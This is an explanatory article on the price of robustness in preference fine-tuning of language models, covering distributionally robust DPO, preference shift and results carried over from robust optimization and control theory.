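# The price of robustness in preference fine-tuning of language models

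## Preference fine-tuning, preference shift and the cost of a hedge

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model can already write fluent text, and developers train it further on judgments of which of two responses is better. Those judgments were made by particular people, on particular prompts, at a particular time, and later users may want something different. Developers can hedge against this by training for the worst case within a range of plausible preferences, instead of fitting only the recorded ones. If the recorded preferences turn out to be right, the hedged model will usually be somewhat worse than one fitted to them alone. This loss is called the price of robustness, a term from operations research.

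### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Response B gives the same two times, plus three paragraphs on egg size, altitude and ice baths.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preferences. The model itself writes two responses to a prompt, and a labeler picks one. Each row of the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not how much better the preferred response was or why.

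Even careful labelers often disagree. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Their labelers still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. If all pairs were equally hard and labelers chose independently, that rate would mean that about 84% of them pick the more popular response. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had already explained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that many comparisons have no clear right answer, especially when the responses are similar, so labelers who understand the task in the same way and try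 to be consistent still disagree.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as a hidden strength for each item, with the observed choices as a noisy reflection of those strengths. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),$$

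where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If 80 labelers in 100 pick the short egg answer, its score is higher by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Only the difference matters; adding five points to both scores changes nothing.

According to *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026), the main limitation is that a single score must underlie every pairwise preference, so the model cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A less obvious problem is that the model cannot distinguish a population in which everyone chooses A with probability 80% from one in which four fifths always choose A and one fifth always choose B, because both produce the same record and a score difference of 1.39.

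A reward model is a neural network that learns these scores. It usually starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, and training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The developers then train the language model, or policy, $\pi$ to earn a high score without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference fine-tuning:

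$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

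The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For the egg, this raises the odds of A against B by a factor of $4^{1/\beta}$. That factor is four when β = 1 and about a million when β = 0.1, the value in Jian and Yang's *TPO* (2026), a paper on training against several kinds of preference shift at once. So an 80% preference among labelers can become near-certainty in the model, and the fifth of people who like the long answer will hardly ever see it.

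DPO, direct preference optimization, reaches the same policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the margin,

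$$m = \beta\,\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big), \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where θ stands for the parameters of the model in training, and $u(y)$ is how far training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value in the reference model. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, averaged over the dataset.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so the egg pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each step makes A more likely and B less likely, with a weight of $\sigma(-m)$ that starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. If the dataset holds eighty votes for A and twenty for B, the updates in the two directions balance at a margin of 1.39, where $\sigma(m)$ is 0.8. But standard DPO data encode each comparison as one winner and one loser, and a single vote for A with none for B produces no updates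 toward B. Jian and Yang prove that the loss on such a pair has no finite minimum and keeps falling as the margin goes to infinity. If plain DPO runs long enough, it therefore pushes the modeled probability that A is preferred toward 1, even though the vote reflects only one labeler's mild preference for brevity.

### Three levels of preference shift

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, list reasons why users' preferences may differ from those in the training data, including geography, demographics, ways of speaking and changing social trends. In their example, most of the training population prefers one of two completions, so the model learns to produce it, but developers then release the model to people who prefer the other.

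Jian and Yang separate three levels at which this can happen. At the group level, the mix of users changes while each group keeps its tastes. Perhaps the labelers were mostly experienced cooks, who want a number, while most of the product's users are teenagers cooking for the first time, who want the three paragraphs. At the prompt level, the requests change. For example, the labelers saw tidy typed questions, but users dictate "egg boil how long". At the preference level, the same people compare the same two answers to the same question but choose differently. After a salmonella scare in the news, the same cooks might well pick B.

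The InstructGPT project included a deliberate preference shift between training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the team really cared about those. For a potentially harmful request, labelers could rank the same two responses in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions.

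The training data are a mixture of groups with shares $\alpha_g$. Within each group, the probability of a comparison is the product of the probability of the prompt, the probability of the two candidate responses given the prompt, and the probability of the verdict given the prompt and responses. Jian and Yang let the shares, prompts and verdicts vary but hold the candidate responses fixed, since the dataset is fixed. When the tuned model is used, the distribution of responses changes too, because the model writes responses that the old one would not have written. Xu and colleagues count the mismatch between the policy in training and the policy that produced the data as a further source of shift.

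To measure how much these shifts reduce accuracy, Jian and Yang built a small benchmark from short social-media texts labeled by emotion. For the group shift, they took six clusters of text that each made up between 3% and 40% of the training data and gave them equal shares in the test. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. For the preference shift, they changed the scoring rule from mostly rewarding fear to mostly rewarding anger. An unhedged DPO model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, picked the preferred response 86.9% of the time without a shift, and 81.8%, 83.2% and 82.9% of the time under the three shifts. These losses are modest. It is a little surprising that swapping fear for anger lowered accuracy by only four points, probably because the two rules rank most of the test pairs the same way. Real changes in taste could reduce accuracy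 much more.

### The worst case within a radius

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, starts from the nominal distribution $P^\circ$, which is the distribution the training data came from, taken at face value. Around it the developer draws an ambiguity set, $\mathcal{U}_\rho = \{P : D(P,P^\circ)\le\rho\}$. The function $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions, and the radius ρ fixes how far the set extends. Training then solves

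$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\text{loss}(\theta)\big].$$

A common reading treats this as a game in which the developer picks a model and an imagined adversary then picks the distribution in the set on which that model performs worst. When the radius is zero, the set contains only one distribution, and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

The choice of distance determines what the adversary may do, and matters at least as much as the radius. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann survey the options in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

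The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move a fifth of the probability. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) show that when the radius is small, the adversary does best by moving probability from the outcome with the lowest loss to the outcome with the highest, leaving the rest unchanged. A single comparison with a very high loss can therefore dominate the result.

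The KL and chi-squared distances spread the extra weight more evenly across comparisons. Both depend on the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, so greatly increasing the weight of one rare comparison quickly uses up the budget. Under KL, the worst case multiplies each comparison's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. Under chi-squared, the extra weight grows linearly with the amount by which the loss exceeds the average, at least for small radii. Gotoh and colleagues show that a small chi-squared hedge is nearly the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the loss. A total variation hedge instead penalizes the range between the best and worst outcomes.

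KL and chi-squared adversaries can only reweight what is already in the data, a limitation Gao and Kleywegt emphasize in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016). If no recorded prompt is about pickling eggs, the worst case won't include one, however large the radius. Total variation in its plain form allows new outcomes, though Kuhn and colleagues note that most researchers use a restricted version that rules them out.

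The Wasserstein distance works differently. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand, and the distance as the least effort needed to shovel one into the shape of the other, where effort depends on how far each grain travels. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget can edit a comparison by slightly rewording the prompt, or by flipping the verdict, which uses a fixed amount of the budget. When the budget is small, the adversary does the most damage with the edits that raise the loss fastest per unit of distance. Because prompts can be edited, the worst case can include unseen prompts as long as they resemble seen ones, and Gao and Kleywegt concluded from a numerical test that the resulting worst cases are more realistic. However, someone has to define how far apart two prompts are. For language models this is usually a distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by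 which a network represents text, and it is far from obvious that prompts with close embeddings are requests a person would call similar.

A hedge is guaranteed to protect only against the distributions in its own uncertainty set. In a stock-keeping example from Gotoh and colleagues, the unhedged decision is to order 24 units. A chi-squared hedge raises the order to 44, while a hedge that only caps how much the adversary can inflate the probability of any outcome lowers it to 18. By the chi-squared measure, the order of 18 is more fragile than the unhedged order.

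### Price and benefit

Write $Q(\theta,P)$ for the quality of model θ when distribution $P$ holds, $\theta_0$ for the unhedged model and $\theta_\rho$ for the model hedged with radius ρ. Then

$$\text{price}(\rho) = Q(\theta_0,P^\circ) - Q(\theta_\rho,P^\circ),$$

$$\text{benefit}(\rho) = \min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho} Q(\theta_\rho,P) - \min_{P\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho} Q(\theta_0,P).$$

The price is the nominal quality lost, and the benefit is the worst-case quality gained.

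The egg is simple enough to work through. Suppose 80% of people prefer A in the nominal distribution, and the true share could be off by up to ρ in either direction. (With only two verdicts, that is a total variation ball.) Since the model leans towards A, the worst case is always the lowest share in the range, and the hedged model fits its margin to that share. Measuring quality by DPO loss gives:

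| Radius ρ | Lowest share preferring A | Margin of the hedged model | Price | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0 | 0.193 | 0.223 |

Raising the radius from 0 to 0.1 adds little to the price of robustness, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds two and a half times as much. At 0.3 the worst case is an even split, so the hedged model keeps a margin of zero. It has learned nothing from the comparison and behaves like the reference model. The price of robustness at that radius, 0.193, equals everything that training on this pair had gained. Hedging helps only if tastes move towards B. If the true share is 90%, the hedged model is worse than the unhedged one by more than the table shows.

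Plotting worst-case protection against nominal quality as the radius grows gives a curve, and choosing a radius means choosing a point on it. Gotoh and colleagues prove that for small radii the curve is close to the best available trade-off, in that hardly any other decision would improve one measure without worsening the other. They also stress that the curve's steepness depends on the problem, and that in some problems a little protection greatly reduces nominal quality.

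In the egg example, the price of robustness cannot be negative, because the 80% is known exactly and the unhedged model is by definition the best one for it. But real training uses a finite sample. The unhedged model is the best one for that sample, including its quirks, and may do worse than a hedged model on new data from the same distribution. Kuhn and colleagues note that several fields discovered this separately and gave it names such as the optimizer's curse, optimization bias and overfitting. DPO seems especially prone to it, because its margins can grow without limit based on single votes.

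Jian and Yang's results include negative prices. With LLaMA-3.2-3B as the base model, their combined hedge raised average accuracy without any shift from 85.2% to 90.6%, a price of −5.3 points. Under all three shifts together, it raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 80.8% to 84.7%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the price was about zero and accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 3.5 points. They also tested the Wasserstein version of DPO from Xu and colleagues, with worse results. On the Qwen model, it lowered average accuracy without shift by 2.0 points and raised the worst-served group's accuracy under shift by 2.4. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, both fell, by 1.2 and 1.5 points respectively.

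There is reason to discount the −5.3. Jian and Yang chose their method's settings, including the radii, from a grid of 640 combinations by average accuracy on validation data without a shift. This search favours radii with a low or negative price, and plain DPO has no radii to search over. The unhedged 3B model also scored below the unhedged 1B model from the same family, which suggests a poor baseline, although the two may have been tested on different pairs. Gotoh and colleagues, summarizing the wider literature, say that a hedged solution may beat the unhedged one on new data, but this isn't guaranteed and any gain is likely to be small.

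In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with total variation hedges of different radii and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. The unhedged model, built on Google's Gemma-2B, averaged 72.3%. Radii of 0.1 and 0.2 gave 72.7% and 72.9%, gains within the error bars or close to it, and even there the score on the harder chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5% while reasoning improved. The average dropped to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and to 46.4% at 1.0. A total variation radius of 1.0 admits every distribution, so it is unsurprising that the model learned little. The average was flat or slightly better at small radii and then fell steeply, though RewardBench is not the distribution the models trained on, so these figures don't strictly measure the performance lost to the hedge on that distribution.

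### Shift, noise and misuse

Researchers propose worst-case training as a remedy for three different problems: preference shift, label noise and misuse. Label noise occurs when a recorded preference differs from what the annotator actually preferred, because they were tired or misread the question. Misuse occurs when someone deliberately tries to get something harmful from the finished model.

In the egg example, twenty labelers in a hundred picked the long answer. The same dataset could call for a different margin in each of three cases. If the twenty misclicked, everyone really prefers A, and the margin should be larger than 1.39. If they meant their choice, 1.39 is right. If they resemble the model's future users, the margin should be smaller.

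Remedies for noise and for shift can therefore conflict. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so some of the disagreement was noise. But a majority vote also discards genuine minority preferences. Worst-case training keeps those preferences in play but can amplify noise, because it puts extra weight on comparisons the model gets wrong, and a good model gets mislabeled comparisons wrong. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many classical methods for handling corrupted data correspond to optimizing for the *best* distribution in the ambiguity set, whereas DRO optimizes for the worst.

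A worst-case hedge may still be useful against noise if it is designed and tested for that purpose. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu and Qian (2026) hedge over the ranking of a fixed list of responses to account for near-ties and inconsistent labelers. They report better results under noise and little loss of performance when the labels are clean. Clean labels are the right test for a hedge against noise, but a hedge against preference shift needs to be tested on preferences that really differ from those in the training data.

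Misuse is less like either of these, because the adversary is now a real person who can try one prompt after another. A single success may be enough, so an average over any distribution of users is a poor guide to the danger. The desired response is often a refusal, and the main drawback of robustness is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. Not all results on attacks measure resistance to misuse. Jian and Yang include a poisoning test in which an attacker flips the labels on 10% to 40% of the training pairs, and they then score the models on clean preferences. They don't test how the finished models respond to harmful requests.

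## What robust optimization and control theory say about the price

Operations researchers and control engineers measured the price of robustness long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In many of their problems, a small hedge reduces performance only slightly, while a large one reduces it a lot. Most exceptions depend on whether errors are independent, whether the unhedged solution is at a smooth maximum of the objective, and whether a fixed law forces a tradeoff.

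### Linear programs and a budget for errors

In a linear program, a planner chooses quantities $x_1,\dots,x_n$ to maximize total value without exceeding certain limits. A typical limit is $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$. If the $x_j$ record which items go on a truck, $a_j$ is the weight of item $j$ and $b$ is the load the truck may carry. Now suppose the weights are uncertain, and item $j$ may weigh up to $\hat a_j$ more or less than $a_j$. Soyster's method, from the early 1970s, requires

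$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \sum_j \hat a_j |x_j| \le b.$$

The second sum is capacity that the planner leaves unused. No combination of weights within the stated ranges can then overload the truck.

The usual complaint is that this gives up too much value. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, a manuscript that appeared in the journal *Operations Research* in 2004, argued that the weights are unlikely to all go wrong at once. They gave the adversary a budget Γ:

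$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S|\le \Gamma}\ \sum_{j\in S} \hat a_j |x_j| \le b.$$

The adversary may push any Γ of the weights to their upper ends but must leave the others unchanged. A fractional Γ lets one more weight move part of the way. Setting Γ to 0 gives the ordinary program, and setting it to $n$ gives Soyster's. The problem is still a linear program, so it remains easy to solve.

In practice more than Γ of the weights will be off, but some will be lower than expected, which helps. If the errors in the $n$ uncertain weights are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability of breaking the limit is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}$. A sharper estimate is $1-\Phi\big((\Gamma-1)/\sqrt n\big)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel, so their typical sum grows like $\sqrt n$, while the worst case grows like $n$.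 To keep the risk below 1%, a planner with 5 uncertain weights has to guard against errors in all 5. With 200 uncertain weights, Γ = 33.9 is enough, or 17% of them, and with 2,000 it is 105, or about 5%.

Bertsimas and Sim tested this on a loading problem with 200 items, a capacity of 4,000, and weights between 20 and 29 that could each be off by 10%:

| Budget Γ | Bound on the risk of overloading | Value of the load | Value lost |
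|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none given | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Full protection (Soyster) | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Raising Γ from 25.5 to 36.8 cuts the risk to about a seventh and lowers the value by less than half a percent. Going from 59.4 to full protection lowers the value by another 3% to remove a risk of at most one in 50,000.

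The price in this table is almost proportional to Γ, at about 0.04% of the value per unit of Γ, even when Γ is small. In the egg example, by contrast, doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the price about three and a half times. The unhedged egg model is at the minimum of a smooth loss curve, so a small step away from it barely raises the loss. The solution to a linear program is at a corner, up against its constraints, so every unit of capacity held in reserve lowers the value.

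The budget helps much less when few coefficients are uncertain. Bertsimas and Sim also tried PILOT4, a problem from a public library of linear programs, in which no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients and each is off by at most 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%, and a smaller budget that bounded the risk of violation at 2.3% still worsened it by 6.9%. The budget also helps less when many coefficients share a few causes. If a damp warehouse makes every crate heavier, the errors don't cancel, so the benefit depends on the number of independent causes rather than the number of crates.

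Too large a budget can even make outcomes more variable. In another experiment, Bertsimas and Sim built portfolios from 150 imaginary stocks, where higher expected returns came with more risk. Without a hedge, all the money went into the riskiest stock, for an expected return of 20% and a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. A budget of 5 lowered these to 18.4% and 2.5 points, and a budget of 40 to 16.8% and 1.3 points. At 45, all the money went into the stock with the best worst-case return. The expected return fell to 15.0%, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and the lowest return in 10,000 simulations improved only from 12.5% to 12.7%.

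Quite small errors in the data may also be enough to make a hedge worthwhile. In *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) compared robust portfolios with the exact optimum for 300 months of past returns on ten assets. If future returns matched the past data perfectly, the exact optimum lowered the probability of a loss by at most 2 to 3 percentage points relative to the better robust portfolios. When they randomly altered each return by up to 2%, one of the robust portfolios always beat the exact optimum. This was a single random trial, though they call such results typical.

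### Controllers that are optimal on average

Much of the motivation for robust optimization came from control engineering, according to Bertsimas and colleagues. A controller repeatedly reads noisy measurements of a system and sends it corrections. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the state of the system follows

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction and $w_t$ is normally distributed noise. The designer minimizes the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, a charge for being off target plus a charge for effort. The exact solution combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements, with a fixed rule that turns the estimate into a correction. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower average cost.

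Engineers use stability margins to describe how wrong a controller's model of the system can be. The gain margin is the factor by which the system's response to corrections can change before errors start to grow instead of dying out. The phase margin is the corresponding limit on lag, in degrees of a cycle. When the controller sees the true state, the optimal rule always tolerates a lag of 60 degrees and a halving of the gain. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) settled an open question by showing that no such guarantee exists when the controller has only noisy measurements.

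The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let $q$ be the weight on being off target and σ the strength of the noise that disturbs the system, and define $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. The loop can be stable only if the true gain is less than $1 + 1/(df)$ times the assumed gain. Raising $q$ and σ can make the tolerated excess arbitrarily small. With both set to 1, the informal note *doyle counterexample* reports that the loop tolerates a true gain between 0.92 and 1.06 times the assumed gain. Its phase margin is 9 degrees, compared with 62 degrees for the controller that sees the true state. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version in which the loop reaches the stability limit when the true gain is 0.07% above the assumed gain.

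Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) show in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that any given LQG controller still tolerates a small enough error in the model. How much error it tolerates depends on the system, so a designer has to check the margin each time.

The problem still turns up in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) computes LQG controllers for part of the system that keeps the mirrors aligned at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. All had phase margins below 10 degrees. Engineers usually want at least 30 because the equipment drifts.

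H-infinity control designs for the worst case by minimizing the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance at any frequency, instead of its average response to noise. MacMillan and McCuller combined the two approaches, minimizing average noise subject to a cap on the loop's peak amplification. The phase margin in radians is at least about one over the cap, so a cap of 1.27 enforces 45 degrees. Their controllers reached roughly that margin, but noise rose as the margin increased. Even so, at the same phase margin as LIGO's hand-tuned controller, their controllers could reduce the loss of detection range about tenfold and the mirror's residual motion about fourfold. The hand-tuned controller fell short of the best available trade-off between noise and margin, so there was room to improve both.

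### A dial between the average and the worst case

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines random noise and an adversary in one control problem. The adversary adds a push $v_t$ to the state at each step and incurs a penalty of $\gamma^2 \|v_t\|^2$. When γ is very large, the penalty keeps the pushes near zero, and the solution is the ordinary average-cost controller. Lowering γ makes the controller more cautious. The smallest workable value of γ corresponds to H-infinity control.

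They also showed that, for large γ, the price of robustness, measured as the extra cost under purely random noise, lies between two multiples of $\gamma^{-4}$. If $1/\gamma^2$ measures the strength of the hedge, this extra cost grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts it to about a quarter. The upper bound is larger when the controller has little influence over some part of the state, and the lower bound is larger when disturbances easily move the controlled system. Both bounds assume that the controller sees the true state, so they do not cover Doyle's example.

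In their simulation of a Boeing 747 in level flight, the hedged controller did about as well as the average-cost optimum under purely random noise. It did better than the average-cost, H-infinity and mixed controllers when the noise had a slowly varying mean, and also when the adversary was present.

Risk-sensitive control leads to the same dial without an adversary. For a reward $f$ and a nominal distribution $P$,

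$$\min_{P'}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[f] + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)\Big\} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{-f/\lambda}\big].$$

The left side has an adversary who picks a distribution $P'$, with a penalty of λ per unit of KL divergence from $P$. The right side has only an average under $P$, in which bad outcomes count exponentially more than good ones. The control theorist David Jacobson studied such exponential costs in 1973. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent later used the left-hand form to model decision-makers who distrust their own models, and λ is their multiplier. In the linear-quadratic problem, λ plays the same role as $\gamma^2$, up to a constant.

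A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise is worth its average, 9, when λ is infinite. Its value falls to 8.4 at λ = 10, 2.3 at λ = 1, and 0.23 at λ = 0.1, which is close to the worst outcome.

Preference fine-tuning already uses the optimistic version of this formula. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, which favours high rewards, whereas the adversary multiplies the nominal probabilities by $e^{-f/\lambda}$, which favours low ones. Lowering β therefore makes the policy follow the learned reward more closely, but lowering λ makes training more cautious.

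### Bode's integral

In some feedback systems, protection in one place has to cost something in another, however clever the design. Hendrik Bode, who worked on telephone amplifiers at Bell Labs, published the basic result in 1945. Let $S(i\omega)$ be the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω. The loop suppresses the disturbance where $|S|$ is below 1 and amplifies it where $|S|$ is above 1. In its modern form, Bode's law is

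$$\int_0^\infty \log|S(i\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_k \operatorname{Re}(p_k),$$

where the $p_k$ are the unstable modes of the open loop, meaning the controller and system in series before anyone closes the feedback. If there are none, the integral is zero, and any suppression at some frequencies requires an equal area of amplification at others. Unstable modes make the balance worse.

The law holds only if the system is linear, its properties don't change over time, the closed loop is stable, and the open-loop response falls off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. If the response falls off only like $1/\omega$, the integral can be lower, and some of the suppression doesn't have to be offset by amplification at other frequencies.

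The damage also depends on how widely the designer can spread the amplification. Suppose a controller with no unstable modes cuts disturbances to a tenth over a band 1 hertz wide. If it can amplify disturbances only within another band 2 hertz wide, the typical amplification there is a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If that second band is 20 hertz wide, the factor is about 1.12.

The LIGO controllers fit this pattern, although their designers do not describe them that way. The unhedged controllers had very high gain at low frequencies, and some had a peak near 10 hertz that was about 70 times the closed loop's gain at zero frequency. Lowering the cap flattened the peak but also reduced the gain at low frequencies, where the controller suppresses the mirror's largest motion.

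### A little robustness

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied what a small hedge does to results on new data. A decision-maker has $n$ data points and chooses $x$ to maximize the average reward $f(x,Y)$, where $Y$ is the uncertain quantity, against an adversary who pays λ per unit of divergence from the data. Write $s = 1/\lambda$ for the strength of the hedge. When $s$ is small and the divergence is KL, the worst-case objective is approximately

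$$\text{mean reward} - \frac{s}{2}\times\text{variance of the reward}.$$

Let $x_s$ be the hedged decision and $x_0$ the unhedged one. Leaving out smaller terms, their theorem gives, for a new data point,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_s,Y)] \approx \mathbb{E}[f(x_0,Y)] - \tfrac12 c\,s^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[f(x_s,Y)] \approx \operatorname{Var}[f(x_0,Y)] - 2c\,s.$$

The constant $c$ is the same in both formulas. It depends on how strongly the reward covaries with its slope in $x$ and on how sharply the mean reward curves at its peak. The hedge moves the decision away from that peak by a distance proportional to $s$. For small $s$, this lowers the mean only in proportion to $s^2$, but it reduces the variance in proportion to $s$, because the variance usually isn't at its minimum where the mean peaks. The mean falls by about $s/4$ for each unit of variance removed.

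In one of their examples, a portfolio of ten assets fitted to 50 months of returns, setting $s = 3$ reduced the estimated variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. In another, a logistic regression on breast cancer data, setting $s = 0.2$ reduced the variance by 33% and raised the average log-likelihood by 1.1%.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much the variance matters. The worst-case objective penalizes each unit of variance by $s/2$, so the reduction improves it by $c\,s^2$. Subtracting the $\tfrac12 c\,s^2$ of lost mean leaves a net gain of $\tfrac12 c\,s^2$, which equals the price. The first step in the egg table also had a similar price and benefit, 0.026 and 0.028. For someone who dislikes variance for its own sake, a small hedge therefore reduces it while sacrificing little average quality. For someone who cares only about average quality, the gain and loss roughly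 cancel if the worst case is as likely as the nominal one.

The theorem assumes independent data points from one fixed distribution, a reward that is smooth and strictly concave in the decision, a large sample and a small $s$. It compares decisions on new data from the same distribution, so it does not directly measure the damage if the distribution changes. Lower variance is still a reason to expect less damage, because a reward with a wide spread is more sensitive to errors in the tails.

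One of the smaller terms is proportional to $s/n$ and can have either sign. When it is positive, a weak enough hedge raises the mean, as in the breast cancer example. This is one way the price of robustness can be negative. The effect disappears as the sample grows. But in the portfolio example, every hedge lowered average utility, even though 50 months is very little data for ten assets.

Gotoh and colleagues propose plotting the mean against the variance for a range of $s$, which they call the robust mean–variance frontier. The true distribution is unknown, so they estimate the curve with the bootstrap. They draw $n$ points from the data with replacement, solve the hedged problem for each $s$, score the decisions on the original data, and average over many repetitions. For the portfolio, the curve suggested an $s$ between 2 and 5. A common practice is to make the ambiguity set large enough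 to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence, which would have meant a much more conservative $s$ of 55, 58 or 63.

### What carries over to preference data

A radius ρ or a multiplier λ can move a preference model from ordinary training to extreme caution, just as it can for a truck or an aircraft, and varying it traces the same kind of trade-off curve. Oversized sets are a danger here too, and the performance of Mandal and colleagues' reward models fell steeply at large radii. A set that contains the true distribution of prompts and verdicts with 95% confidence would probably be enormous, since text varies in far more ways than the returns on ten assets, so the usual confidence levels look like a poor way to pick a radius for preference data.

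A small budget Γ gives good protection only when errors are close to independent. Misclicks by different labelers mostly are, so in a large dataset they partly cancel. But if users as a group come to want shorter answers, thousands of comparisons change in the same direction. A radius that is more than large enough for label noise may therefore be too small for this kind of preference shift, even when both alter the same number of comparisons.

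The quadratic price is less certain for language models. The DPO loss is convex in the margin, which corresponds to the concave reward that Gotoh and colleagues maximize. The egg example has only one margin, so it behaves as the theory predicts. In a real model, the margins of millions of pairs depend on shared weights through a deep network, and the loss is not convex in those weights. Training may also stop far from any optimum, and plain DPO on single votes has no finite optimum. Without an optimum to start from, there is no proof that the first step away from the unhedged model has a small price, or any price at all.

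Preference fine-tuning also has no known counterpart of Bode's law, meaning a theorem that fixes a total developers have to divide between groups of users. When two groups want different answers to the same prompt and the model cannot tell them apart, serving one better means serving the other worse. But the model may be able to tell them apart from the wording of the request, and better data or a larger network may help both groups. The performance lost to a preference hedge therefore has to be measured in each case. Researchers have measured losses from robustness most thoroughly for image classifiers, where adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

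## Why adversarially trained classifiers lose accuracy

An image classifier assigns each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Tiny changes to the pixels, usually invisible to people, can make an otherwise excellent classifier wrong about nearly every picture. Adversarial training hedges against such changes by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta;\,x',\,y)\Big].$$

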